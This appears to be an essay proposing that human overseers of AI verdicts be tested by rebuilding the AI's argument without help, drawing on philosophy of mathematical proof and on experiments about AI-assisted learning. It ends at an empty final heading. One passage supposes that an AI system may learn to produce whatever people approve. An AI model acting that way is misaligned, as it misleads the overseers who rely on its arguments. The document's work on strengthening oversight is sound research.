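# Rebuilding an AI's argument without help as a test of understanding

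## What the test asks of an overseer

A rebuilding test checks whether a person who approves an AI system's conclusion has understood the reasoning behind it. An examiner asks the person to rebuild that reasoning without the AI. Mathematics teachers have long set students a similar task with proofs. For people who supervise AI, the test is still mostly a proposal.

Suppose an AI coding agent reviews a change to a hospital's appointment system that removes a lock, which makes other programs wait while one program is using a record. The agent concludes that the change is safe. It explains that only one program writes to the appointment records, and every program that reads them uses a finished copy made between writes. So no two programs can overwrite each other's work, and no program can read a half-written record. The engineer on duty finds the explanation clear, agrees with it and approves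 the change.

The engineer's signature doesn't show whether the engineer judged the matter or merely assented, because it would look the same either way. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes this point about approve-or-reject oversight in general. Someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it, though Lumbroso grants that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation. A clear explanation doesn't settle the question either. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An engineer who had followed the argument would be expected to say "That makes sense", but so would one who had only been persuaded by a fluent paragraph.

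A *verdict* is a conclusion that an AI system gives a person to approve, such as "this change is safe" or "this theorem is true". The *overseer* is the person who must approve or reject the verdict and who is responsible for that decision. *AI-aided evaluation* means judging an AI's output with help from AI. In the hospital case, the help was the agent's own explanation. It can also be a critique by a second model or a debate between two models.

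Researchers study these arrangements because human judgments help to train AI systems and authorise what they do, while the systems increasingly have more information about the task than the people judging them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, call this problem scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, also expect AI to produce more than human reviewers can check long before it produces work that experts cannot understand.

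In a rebuilding test, the overseer must produce the reasoning for a verdict without AI help. The test has two forms. In *rebuilding after reading*, the overseer studies the AI's argument, the examiner takes it away, and the overseer sets it out again from scratch. In *rebuilding from hints*, the overseer sees only the verdict and some hints, and has to work out the rest. The hospital engineer, tested after reading, would start with a blank page and have to explain why the lock can be removed. A colleague tested from hints would get the proposed change, the verdict "safe", and perhaps the remark that the lock had served two purposes.

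Both forms of the test measure how well the overseer understands the reasons for a verdict, not whether the verdict is right. An overseer can fail to rebuild the argument for a true verdict, or can accurately rebuild a flawed argument.

### Verifying an argument and understanding it

Besides reading the argument, the engineer could have searched the code to see how many programs write to the records and whether every program that reads them uses a finished copy, then confirmed that the conclusion follows. *Verifying* an argument means establishing in this way that each step is correct.

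*Understanding* the argument means seeing why it consists of these steps, in this order. The lock stopped writers from overwriting each other and kept readers away from half-finished records. Anyone who removes it has to show that something else now does each job, which is why the argument needs those two facts about the system and can ignore the rest. An engineer who sees this will also see, six months later, that giving a second program permission to write makes the approval invalid, which someone who had only checked off the facts could easily miss.

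Mathematicians drew this distinction long ago. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, the philosophers Hamami and Morris quote Henri Poincaré, who asked in 1908 whether understanding a proof consists in checking that each inference obeys the rules. He answered that it does for some people, who will say they understand once they are convinced, but that most want to know why the inferences are "linked together in one order rather than in another". Hamami and Morris also cite a 1950 remark by Bourbaki, the shared pen name of a group of mainly French mathematicians, that readers have not really understood a proof if they have only checked its deductions one by one, without trying to see the ideas that led to this chain "in preference to every other one".

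Software can now verify some proofs by itself. Lean is a program that checks every step of a suitably written proof against the axioms, and a proof that passes has what may be called a *formal certificate*. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) discusses one case, OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a Lean version with it, and a human reader can add almost nothing to the verification of those steps. Understanding why the result holds is, as the paper puts it, a "distinct" achievement from establishing it.

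An overseer with a formal certificate can reasonably accept the verdict "this theorem is true" without understanding the argument, provided somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended theorem. This check is needed because a proof checker will just as readily accept a proof of a slightly different theorem. The case for doing without understanding is much weaker in the hospital, where nobody has a certificate for the facts about the software and the approval has to remain valid after changes that nobody has listed yet.

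Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, takes a stricter position even within mathematics, arguing that people who publish an AI-obtained proof must accept full responsibility for its correctness, and that this requires complete understanding of every argument in it. That requirement seems too strong, because responsibility for correctness can rest partly on a formal certificate, which Boldt also wants authors to supply. But a certificate cannot replace the ability to explain the result. Boldt reports that referees for First Proof, a project that sets AI systems research-level mathematics questions, complained that the AI solutions laid out routine steps in exhausting detail and glossed over the new and interesting ones. Such a text gives readers many steps to check but little help in understanding why the argument works.

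Hamami and Morris go further than the mathematicians they quote. They hold that a reader understands a proof if and only if the reader has been able to reconstruct the plan behind it. If they are right, an examiner who asks for a reconstruction is testing something very close to understanding itself, not just a symptom of it. But the reader they describe works out the plan from the written proof, so an examiner who takes the text away adds a demand on memory that is not part of their definition.

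### Weaker tests

An examiner who wants to know whether the engineer understood has cheaper options than rebuilding:

- **Saying that one understands.** The engineer passed this test by signing. So would Poincaré's contented verifiers.
- **Answering questions.** An examiner asks what the lock was for, or whether the change would still be safe with two writing programs. Mathematics educators have developed proof comprehension tests, sets of questions or tasks that measure how well a reader understands a given proof.
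- **Summarising with the text at hand.** The engineer puts the argument in different words while the AI's explanation stays on the screen. Deciding what to keep takes some understanding. Rewording takes very little.
- **Rebuilding.** The explanation and the AI are both gone, and the engineer has to supply the steps and the connections between them.

The case for calling rebuilding the strictest of these tests is that it leaves the overseer the most to supply. A text on the screen supplies the steps and their order. Even a question gives away part of the argument, since an examiner who asks about a second writing program reveals that the number of writers matters. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) also distinguish reading from rebuilding in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, where they argue that an operator who can read a rationale but could not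 regenerate it under pressure has transparency in name only.

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper about university mathematics, gives a more general reason to remove the AI. When a student works with AI, the examiner sees work that combines the student's competence with the AI's, and needs further evidence to draw a conclusion about the student.

But Osano also gives reason to doubt the claim. By Osano's account, universities for decades had students reproduce standard proofs because these were easy to mark, and treated success as a sign of understanding. Much of what they certified was only the ability to reproduce a proof. Students likewise learn to state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it in a proof. Working without help doesn't guarantee understanding, since an overseer with a good memory might recite the argument about the lock and then struggle when somebody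 mentions a second writer.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an examination on programs that students may write with AI. During the examination, the examiner draws questions from specific lines of the code, including some on what it would do if an input or a condition changed. A student who had memorised a model's explanation would probably have no answer ready, so for that student a good question is a stricter test than a request to repeat the explanation. Whether rebuilding deserves its place at the top therefore depends on what the examiner accepts as a rebuilt argument.

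### Whether anyone has tried it on overseers

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure, in which overseers see an AI's verdict and its argument, make their decisions, and then try to rebuild the argument after it is removed. Research on AI-aided evaluation has mostly measured whether people reach the right answer.

Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected decisions from 507 human judges. In the basic version, a judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two AI debaters each defended one statement, and chose again.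 Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

These results matter for oversight, but a correct choice between two statements is weak evidence that the judge understood the argument, since guessing is right half the time. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing comprehension when they asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic, to see whether what they had learned from the debate carried over. Accuracy on that statement went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a reported p-value of 1.0, the difference gives no statistical support for a carry-over. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had judges write a justification alongside their final judgment. A justification gives the judge's own reasons for an answer, but even a good one can leave out most of the argument the judge read.

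Experiments with programmers come closer. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tested how well people understood code they had written alone, code they had produced with a language model and code they had never seen, with small alterations planted in each. Participants weren't told the purpose at the start, so that they wouldn't study the code unusually hard. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) gave one group of 26 participants an editor that blocked each AI-written change until they had explained its causal logic. They had to give reasons at the point of approval, which is when an overseer would have to give them. But they explained only one block of code at a time, and explaining something on the spot is easier than rebuilding an argument that is no longer available.

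The closest experiment comes from economics. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in the form of an email from their boss. Participants had to study several sources of information, diagnose the problem and propose a solution. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, all participants had to state the root cause of the problem in their own words and answer some recall questions, without the assistant.

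The assistant raised scores on the main task by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones. On the follow-up, the less educated group gained 0.17 and the more educated group gained a small amount that was not statistically significant. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did substantially better on the follow-up only if they also made a sustained effort. Because participants chose how hard to work, this last comparison doesn't establish that effort caused the difference. It does suggest that a good AI-aided answer is weak evidence of what its author could say without the AI. The experiment differs from an overseer's test in two ways. Participants produced a diagnosis rather than judging one that an AI had given them, and stating a root cause requires a good deal less than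 setting out the reasoning that leads to it.

Lin and colleagues also propose testing overseers directly. They want institutions to hold periodic drills in which the people who sign off AI output reconstruct the task without assistance. Their minimum standard for oversight includes three capacities, one of which is rebuilding the chain of reasoning under time pressure, yet they say the standard does not require full reconstruction. These statements are consistent if an overseer must reconstruct the key structure but may leave out lesser steps, which is roughly how they word their checks. Their position paper does not include a trial of the drills.

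Bodkin and colleagues have worked out a much more detailed protocol. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research at a frontier laboratory and call in the people responsible at short notice for an examination like a thesis defence. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers, and a failure would halt any release that depended on the work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires people to demonstrate understanding before work can continue, and nobody has yet piloted theirs. Its results could also differ from those of a rebuilding test, because the auditors' questions supply much of the structure, the work can stay on the screen, and only one team member needs to be able to answer for each important aspect.

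So the evidence on rebuilding has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the philosophy of proof and from research on how students read and reproduce proofs. Applying it to overseers needs care. A student usually rebuilds a proof that mathematicians have long accepted, from a text written for teaching, and risks at worst a poor mark. An overseer has to make a decision when the argument may be wrong and the system that produced it may have learned to produce whatever people approve.

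## What counts as having rebuilt the argument

Suppose two engineers take the test on the hospital lock. The first states the AI's two facts about the appointment records and concludes that the lock can be removed. The second writes the same and adds that the lock used to serve two purposes, each of which is now served by something else. A marker who only checks for the steps in the AI's text might give both full marks. To tell them apart, the marker needs a standard that also covers why the argument includes each step.

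Hamami and Morris equate understanding a proof with reconstructing the plan behind it. They define both the plan and the reconstruction precisely enough for a marker to use as a standard.

### The plan as a tree of goals

The idea of a plan comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, who describes plans as intentions that lead to more specific intentions. Someone who intends to spend the summer in Paris then forms an intention to go by train, and later one to catch a particular train. In a proof, every intention is to establish one statement from others. Hamami and Morris call it an intention "to show" if it is too big to carry out in one step, and an intention "to infer" if it needs only a single deduction.

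The plan is an ordered tree of such goals, with the theorem at the root. Each goal "to show" has a subplan, an ordered list of smaller goals that together achieve it. Every branch ends in a goal "to infer".

Their toy example is the claim that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The author splits this goal into three: show it for even n, show it for odd n, then infer it for all n. The first two are proved with some algebra. The third is the last line of the written proof, but it is part of the author's first decision, which was to split the goal. A reader can verify the proof line by line, but to understand it they have to work from the root of the tree, the original goal.

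Reconstruction has two parts:

- **Tracking.** The reader recovers the tree, which means seeing where the author split a goal and into what.
- **Rationality.** The reader reproduces, by her own reasoning, the decision behind each split. In the toy example it is enough to know that treating even and odd numbers separately is a standard way to prove something about all whole numbers.

The first engineer has given only the lowest-level points of the argument. The second has also explained how to reach them, by listing what the lock did and then finding a replacement for each job.

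### A worked case: McKay's proof

Proofs that are easy to verify but hard to understand best show why the rationality part matters. Hamami and Morris use a group theory proof that James McKay published in 1959. One small group is enough of an example to follow it.

Three objects in a row can be rearranged in six ways. One of these, written 1, leaves everything in place. Three are swaps, which exchange two objects. The last two are cycles, which move every object one place left or right, with the end object going round to the other end. Doing one rearrangement and then another always gives one of the six, called their *product*, and every rearrangement has an *inverse* that undoes it. A collection that behaves like this is a *group*, and the number of its members, here six, is its *order*.

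Cauchy's theorem says that if a prime p divides the order of a finite group, then the group has an element x other than 1 with xᵖ = 1. McKay proved slightly more, that the number of solutions to xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. Since 1 is a solution, that number is at least p, so there must be others.

With p = 3, the proof starts with every ordered triple (a, b, c) of rearrangements whose product abc is 1. There are 36 of them, because a and b can each be any of the six rearrangements and c must then be the inverse of ab. Two triples are in the same class if one is a rotation of the other, as (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) are. Rotation keeps the product at 1, because if abc = 1, then bc is the inverse of a, so bca = 1. A triple whose entries are all equal is alone in its class. Any other triple has three different rotations, so its class has three members.

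The triples that are alone in their class have the form (x, x, x) with x³ = 1, so there is one for each solution of x³ = 1. If r is the number of solutions and s is the number of larger classes, then r + 3s = 36. Both 36 and 3s are multiples of 3, so r is too. In this group the solutions are 1 and the two 3-cycles, which gives 3 classes of one member and 11 classes of three, and 3 + 33 = 36. For a group of order n and any prime p that divides n, the same count gives r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹.

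Each step is easy to check, but the theorem doesn't mention triples, and a reader can finish the proof without knowing why it uses them. Hamami and Morris imagine this reader asking why McKay introduced that set, why he sorted it by rotation, and how anyone thought of counting it twice.

A marker could write out the plan as a root and six other nodes. The four numbered goals follow Hamami and Morris, and the two lettered ones split the second goal into parts.

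Root: show that the number r of solutions to x³ = 1 is a multiple of 3.

1. Show that there are 36 triples with product 1.
2. Show that the number of these triples is also r + 3s.
   - a. Show that rotation sorts them into classes of one or three.
   - b. Show that the classes of one correspond to the solutions of x³ = 1.
3. Infer that r + 3s = 36.
4. Infer that r is a multiple of 3.

An overseer who studied the proof yesterday might write, "Take the triples with product 1. There are 36, since the third entry is forced. Group them by rotation, which gives r classes of one and s classes of three. So r + 3s = 36, and 3 divides r." All six nodes are there, in order, under the right root. The examiner then asks why anyone trying to count solutions of x³ = 1 would look at triples with product 1, and the overseer answers, "Because you can count them in two ways." The overseer has passed the tracking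 part but failed the rationality part at the root, because this answer, though true, describes a later step in the proof and gives no reason to expect, before starting, that this set would be worth counting.

McKay supplied the missing reason himself, in a few lines before the proof. The easiest case is p = 2, which can be checked in the group's multiplication table. Each of the six rows contains exactly one 1, because each member has exactly one inverse, so the table has six 1s. A 1 on the diagonal marks a solution of x² = 1. The 1s off the diagonal come in pairs, since ab = 1 implies ba = 1, so an even number of 1s must be left on the diagonal. The two cycles are inverses of each other, which puts two 1s off the diagonal, and the four on the diagonal belong to 1 and the three swaps.

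Moving from 2 to 3 turns pairs into triples. Swapping a pair becomes rotating a triple, and lying on the diagonal becomes having three equal entries. An overseer who can say this has a reason for every choice that looked arbitrary. (The remark about the table would also make a good hint for someone rebuilding the proof without having read it.)

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) discusses a case similar to McKay's proof, Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. A reader needs only basic facts about sets to check the proof, but a good deal more to understand why Zagier would start from the whole-number triples (x, y, z) with x² + 4yz = p.

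### Marking a partial answer

Hamami and Morris measure partial understanding by the proportion of the plan that a person successfully reconstructs, and they suggest giving more weight to nodes where the reasoning is harder. They don't require the whole plan, which hardly anyone rebuilds. Because the plan is a tree, a marker can also identify exactly where an answer went wrong.

The weights can change the score a lot. Suppose each of the seven nodes in the McKay plan is worth one mark, and the overseer above loses only the root's mark because they gave no reason for the first split. The score is six out of seven, or 86%. If the marker instead decides that choosing the triples is the main idea of the proof and makes the root worth five marks, the same answer scores six out of eleven, or 55%.

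Hamami and Morris let the pass mark depend on context and say that finding the right values is an empirical question. They also leave open whether it should depend on particular parts of the plan, such as its upper levels. For an overseer it probably should, because a percentage alone lets someone make up for missing the main idea by being thorough about the algebra. It seems better for the examiner to name in advance a few required nodes, usually near the root, and to use the weighted share for everything else. An overseer who writes "then some routine algebra shows the sum is even" has lost very little, provided the algebra is routine and the overseer could do it if asked.

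### Understanding as a set of abilities

The main rival account is in *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026), which argues that to understand something in mathematics is to have certain abilities. Its definition doesn't mention plans. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand groups will list things the student can do, such as recognising examples of groups and applying theorems about them. Avigad says that when we talk of understanding a concept, we are referring to a "bundle of abilities" of this kind. For a proof, the abilities include justifying each inference and discovering the proof "and others like it", which goes well beyond reproducing one argument.

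Hamami and Morris reply that the two accounts are compatible. Theirs describes how a person comes to understand a proof, and Avigad's describes the state the person is in afterwards. Reconstructing a plan requires certain abilities, above all reasoning from a goal to a subplan, so anyone who has done it will have some of the abilities on Avigad's list.

This mostly works, but the accounts can differ on a reader who later forgets the argument. Hamami and Morris write in their definition that the reader "has been able to" reconstruct the plan. An engineer who did so in March and had forgotten it all by September would still meet that definition, but would no longer have the ability. An overseer has to answer for a decision after making it, so Avigad's view is the better guide here, and a marker should credit what the overseer can do on the day of the test. The tree is still useful as a list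 of what to look for.

In the critical section of their paper, Hamami and Morris check their account against eleven abilities that Avigad listed in 2008. They sort them as follows:

| Where they place it | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the plan | outlining the proof; picking out its key steps; explaining why steps are natural; saying where each hypothesis is needed; seeing the proof as an adaptation of a simpler one |
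| Verifying the proof | answering challenges to its correctness; offering generalisations |
| General mathematical skill | recasting the proof in other terms; giving examples; calculating something the theorem says exists; relating the proof to a diagram |

So their account explains five of the eleven. They accept that it may leave out part of what understanding a proof involves, and that there may be other kinds of understanding. They don't settle what a full account should include.

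This sorting is a little too convenient, because an ability that doesn't fit under one heading can always be moved to another. Classing generalising as verification is odd, since the missing reason in McKay's proof was itself a generalisation, from pairs to triples. An overseer also needs to be able to answer challenges, whatever that ability is called, because the AI's argument may be wrong.

A marker can test some of this by asking, after the plan is rebuilt, what goes wrong in McKay's proof if 4 replaces the prime. A row of four such as (a, b, a, b) returns to itself after two rotations, so its class has two members and the count no longer works. An overseer who finds this knows why the theorem specifies a prime. Hamami and Morris don't require readers to be able to say what would happen if the proof were different, but they expect that those with enough expertise usually can.

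### When the overseer gives a different argument

An overseer asked to rebuild McKay's argument for the six rearrangements could ignore the triples and try each rearrangement. Doing a swap three times gives the same swap, not 1, so the swaps fail. The two cycles and 1 succeed, so the number of solutions is 3, a multiple of 3.

This answer is correct and complete, and it shows that the overseer understands why the verdict holds for this group. But it doesn't show any understanding of McKay's argument, which works for every finite group, including ones far too large to search. The marker should therefore record a pass on the verdict and no pass on the AI's argument.

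Whether an independent argument is enough depends on what the overseer is approving. If it is only the statement that this group has the right number of solutions, an independent argument is arguably worth more than a faithful reconstruction, because it doesn't inherit the AI's mistakes. If other people are going to rely on the AI's method, for instance by applying it to other groups, the overseer still has to show that they understand that method.

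It is harder to decide when an argument counts as different. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the human proofs. They then used an AI judge to compare the results with the proofs in Thomas Heath's standard English translation. The judge checked whether both proofs pass through the same key intermediate conclusions, meaning the facts that each proof can't do without. Drawing a line or placing a point didn't count as a key conclusion. If the key conclusions matched, the judge attributed any remaining difference to the level of detail.

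By this test, about 68% of the proofs from Claude Opus 4.6 followed the human route at a different level of detail, and about 27% took a different valid route. Two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, reviewed 18 of the proofs that the judge had called different. They agreed about all 18 but found four borderline, so a marker who uses the test should expect some disputes. The share of proofs that took a different route rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. These figures compare AI proofs with human ones, so they don't show how often an overseer will depart from an AI's argument, but they do suggest that a marker should be more prepared for a different route when the argument is long.

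The key intermediate conclusions in McKay's proof are the two counts, 36 and r + 3s. An answer that reaches both, in either order, counts as McKay's argument. Hamami and Morris make a similar allowance in an earlier paper, *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*. A mathematician can prove that two sets are equal by showing that each contains the other, and it doesn't matter which half comes first.

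An overseer may also give McKay's steps with a reason that McKay never mentioned, such as "I wanted the solutions to be the things that stay put under some operation that moves everything else round in threes. Rotating triples does that, and requiring the product to be 1 makes the total easy to count." This is a good route from the goal to the subplan. Hamami and Morris would say that such a reader understands the proof, though not in the way its author intended. The marker should pass the answer, because the rationality part tests the overseer's own reasoning, which doesn't have to match McKay's.

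### When the AI had no plan

An AI's argument may never have had a plan behind it, which is a problem for any test that asks people to recover one. In their earlier paper, Hamami and Morris imagine a computer that runs a random search and arrives at exactly the same proof as a mathematician. They think people would credit the mathematician with a plan but hesitate to credit the computer with one. They conclude that the plan belongs to whoever produced the proof, not to the text.

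In their later paper, Hamami and Morris suggest that a reader can treat a proof as if a rational planner had produced it, and look for a plan that would have led there. People already do this with human proofs, some of which mathematicians find partly by luck. Some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs in number theory anticipated the methods of group theory, so later readers could give them rational plans that Euler and Gauss could not have thought of. Hamami and Morris's AI example is a short proof by NaturalProver, an early language model for mathematics. A person can read the proof much like a textbook exercise. In a footnote they add that "grasping a viable plan" may describe such cases better than reconstructing one.

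That wording suits a marker well, who only has to judge whether the overseer's plan would take a sensible person from the verdict to these steps, not what went on inside the model. It also limits what a pass means, because an overseer who has found a viable plan understands the argument on the page but may still know nothing about why the AI produced it.

The approach assumes that a person can find a viable plan. Hamami and Morris support this by noting how human-like the output of language models is, and a short proof by induction is an easy case. The evidence from the Euclid experiment is more mixed. About 40% of the citations in the Claude Opus proofs were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. This is because the models tended to build from the foundations where Euclid would cite an earlier theorem. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer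 established propositions, but the instruction made almost no difference. A reader of such a proof has to find the larger units herself.

She may well succeed. In the proofs that took a different route, on average 47% of the citations that only the AI made were to results that the human proof also ultimately depended on. But Euclid's propositions are small compared with the proofs of 2026. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that by September nobody had publicly claimed to have read OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in full, let alone to have found its methods natural in hindsight. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that proofs will arrive with no group of humans to ask "how did you come up with that?", the same question an overseer has to answer in the rationality part.

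The examiner should therefore write out the tree and a reason for each split before setting the test. If no one available can supply the reasons, it would be unfair to fail an overseer for lacking them, and the examiner can mark only the tracking part.

### Verdicts that rest on evidence

Most of the verdicts that overseers approve are not theorems. Suppose the hospital's appointment system sometimes books two patients into the same slot. An AI agent writes a fix, and its verdict is that the new version can go to every clinic. It cites four facts:

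- In two small clinics, the old version double-booked about once in every 10,000 bookings.
- The new version then ran in those clinics for 40,000 bookings without a double booking.
- Engineers replayed the busiest hour on record at the largest clinic through the new version, again without a double booking.
- The new version passes all 900 automated tests, none of which makes two bookings at the same moment.

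An overseer can't learn by reasoning alone that there were 40,000 bookings or that none of them went wrong, so the examiner should give the facts back, in no particular order and with the unimportant ones left in. To rebuild the argument, the overseer has to work out what each fact supports, how strongly, and why anyone would have looked for it.

This argument also forms a tree. Showing that the new version is fit for every clinic requires showing first that it double-books less often in the trial clinics, and then that the improvement will carry over to busier ones. At the old rate, there would have been about four double bookings in 40,000. If the fix had changed nothing and double bookings happen independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%, so seeing none is strong evidence for the first claim.

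The second goal is needed because double bookings happen when two people book at the same moment, which is rarer in a small clinic. The trial can't show whether this goal is met, which is why the replay is included. One hour of replay is limited evidence, but it bears directly on the second goal. The 900 tests add almost nothing on either goal, because none of them has two people booking at the same moment.

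Suppose an overseer writes, "There were no double bookings in the trial and none in the replay, and all 900 tests passed, so it's safe to release." The facts and the conclusion are correct, but the overseer should fail because the answer has no tree. It doesn't compare the trial with the old rate or say what the replay adds, and it counts the tests as evidence about the fault when they have no bearing on it.

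Changing one of the facts is a good way to check whether an overseer understands how much each fact supports the conclusion. Suppose the old version had double-booked only once in 100,000 bookings. Then a run of 40,000 without a double-booking would happen about two times in three even if the fix did nothing, so the trial would be much weaker evidence that the fix worked. An overseer who still answers "but there were none in 40,000" has remembered the number without understanding why it was evidence.

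Hamami and Morris don't extend their account to evidence, but the extension is small. They took the notion of a plan from a theory of ordinary action, and they speak of the plan behind a bank robbery. They also compare their degrees of understanding with those of Kelp, a philosopher who measures how well someone understands a phenomenon partly by their grasp of the "support relations" between the facts about it. The hospital overseer has to rebuild those relations.

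Unlike a deduction, which is either valid or not, evidence supports a conclusion to some degree, and two competent engineers could disagree about how much to trust one replayed hour. The marker should accept any weight for the replay that the overseer can defend. There is much less room for disagreement about the trial and the tests, and an overseer who gives the 900 tests more weight than the trial has not rebuilt the argument.

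## Which kinds of help to take away

An overseer who still had access to the AI during the test could have asked it which facts mattered most and avoided the mistake about the 900 automated tests. The written answer would then have had a proper tree, and the marker would probably have passed it without being able to tell whether it showed the overseer's understanding or the AI's.

Exams give an idea of how much an AI can help. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* cites a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues in which access to AI raised students' scores on graduate bioprocess engineering exams by an average of 36%.

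A sceptic could reply that people who work through a problem with an AI usually learn it along the way, so taking the AI away afterwards would change little. Several experiments bear on this, though none tested overseers.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on problems and then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Others had a tutor version with the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks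 and notes.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar online experiment with 704 adults in the UK, who practised fraction arithmetic and then solved six new problems alone. One group practised without AI, and another had an assistant that gave complete answers only to people who explicitly asked for them.

The table shows average scores. For the Turkish students with AI, each score is the no-AI average plus the effect estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

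| Group | Score while practising | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Turkish students, tutor version | 65% | 32% |
| Turkish students, no AI | 28% | 32% |
| UK adults, AI assistant | 77% | 62% |
| UK adults, no AI | 68% | 65% |

A rebuilding test depends on whether a good performance with AI shows what the person can do alone, and in both experiments it didn't. The Turkish students with the tutor version scored more than twice as high in practice as students with textbooks, then did no better in the exam. In the UK, the AI group's average fell by 15 points when the assistant was removed, while the other group's fell by three. People usually cite these experiments on whether AI damages learning, but the test doesn't depend on that question, and the results on it are mixed. The plain chatbot left the Turkish students worse off than classmates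 who never had it, but the tutor version did no measurable harm, and the three-point gap between the two UK groups was not statistically significant.

Programmers are closer to the hospital engineer. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

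The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and wasn't significantly faster at the programming. (A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap.) The gap was largest on the questions about finding faults, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Judging by finished work would have put the AI group ahead, because everyone with AI completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

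In Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, researchers took the AI away without warning. American adults, some of them using an AI that already had the solutions, worked on 12 fraction problems and then had to do three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the rest. Some of that gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid this by copying answers. A second experiment instead excluded people based on a test given beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

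So the size of the drop varies a lot, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise concludes from controlled experiments that the design of the interaction matters. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while people who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who had no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. Overseers may have one of the larger drops, because they receive a finished argument, which is more like getting an answer than a hint.

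### How much people think they understand

People are bad at judging whether they could manage without an AI, so asking overseers is a poor substitute for testing them, though it would take much less effort. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a mechanism. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, people felt they knew how things like bicycles and zips work, but became less confident when they had to explain them in detail. The same paper cites work by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations of itself, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

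*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) warns that even good explanations can leave people believing they have understood more than they have. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered this gap in their own understanding by trying to explain, which a rebuilding test also requires. An examiner could ask overseers to rate their understanding before and after the attempt, so that they learn something about how well they judge it even if nobody marks the answer.

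It is less clear whether using AI makes people more overconfident than they already were. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 participants, mostly students, learn an academic concept with one of four chatbots. The group with a plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher who marked their explanations gave them only 1.90 out of 3. A group whose chatbot worked with self-explanations rated themselves lower and scored higher, though the difference in scores wasn't significant with so few people.

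Students in Turkey who used the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. But the programmers who used AI reported learning less than the others did, and they were right. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups in how accurately people predicted their own scores. The safest conclusion is that an overseer's confidence can't replace the test, whether or not AI has inflated that confidence.

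### Help while studying the argument

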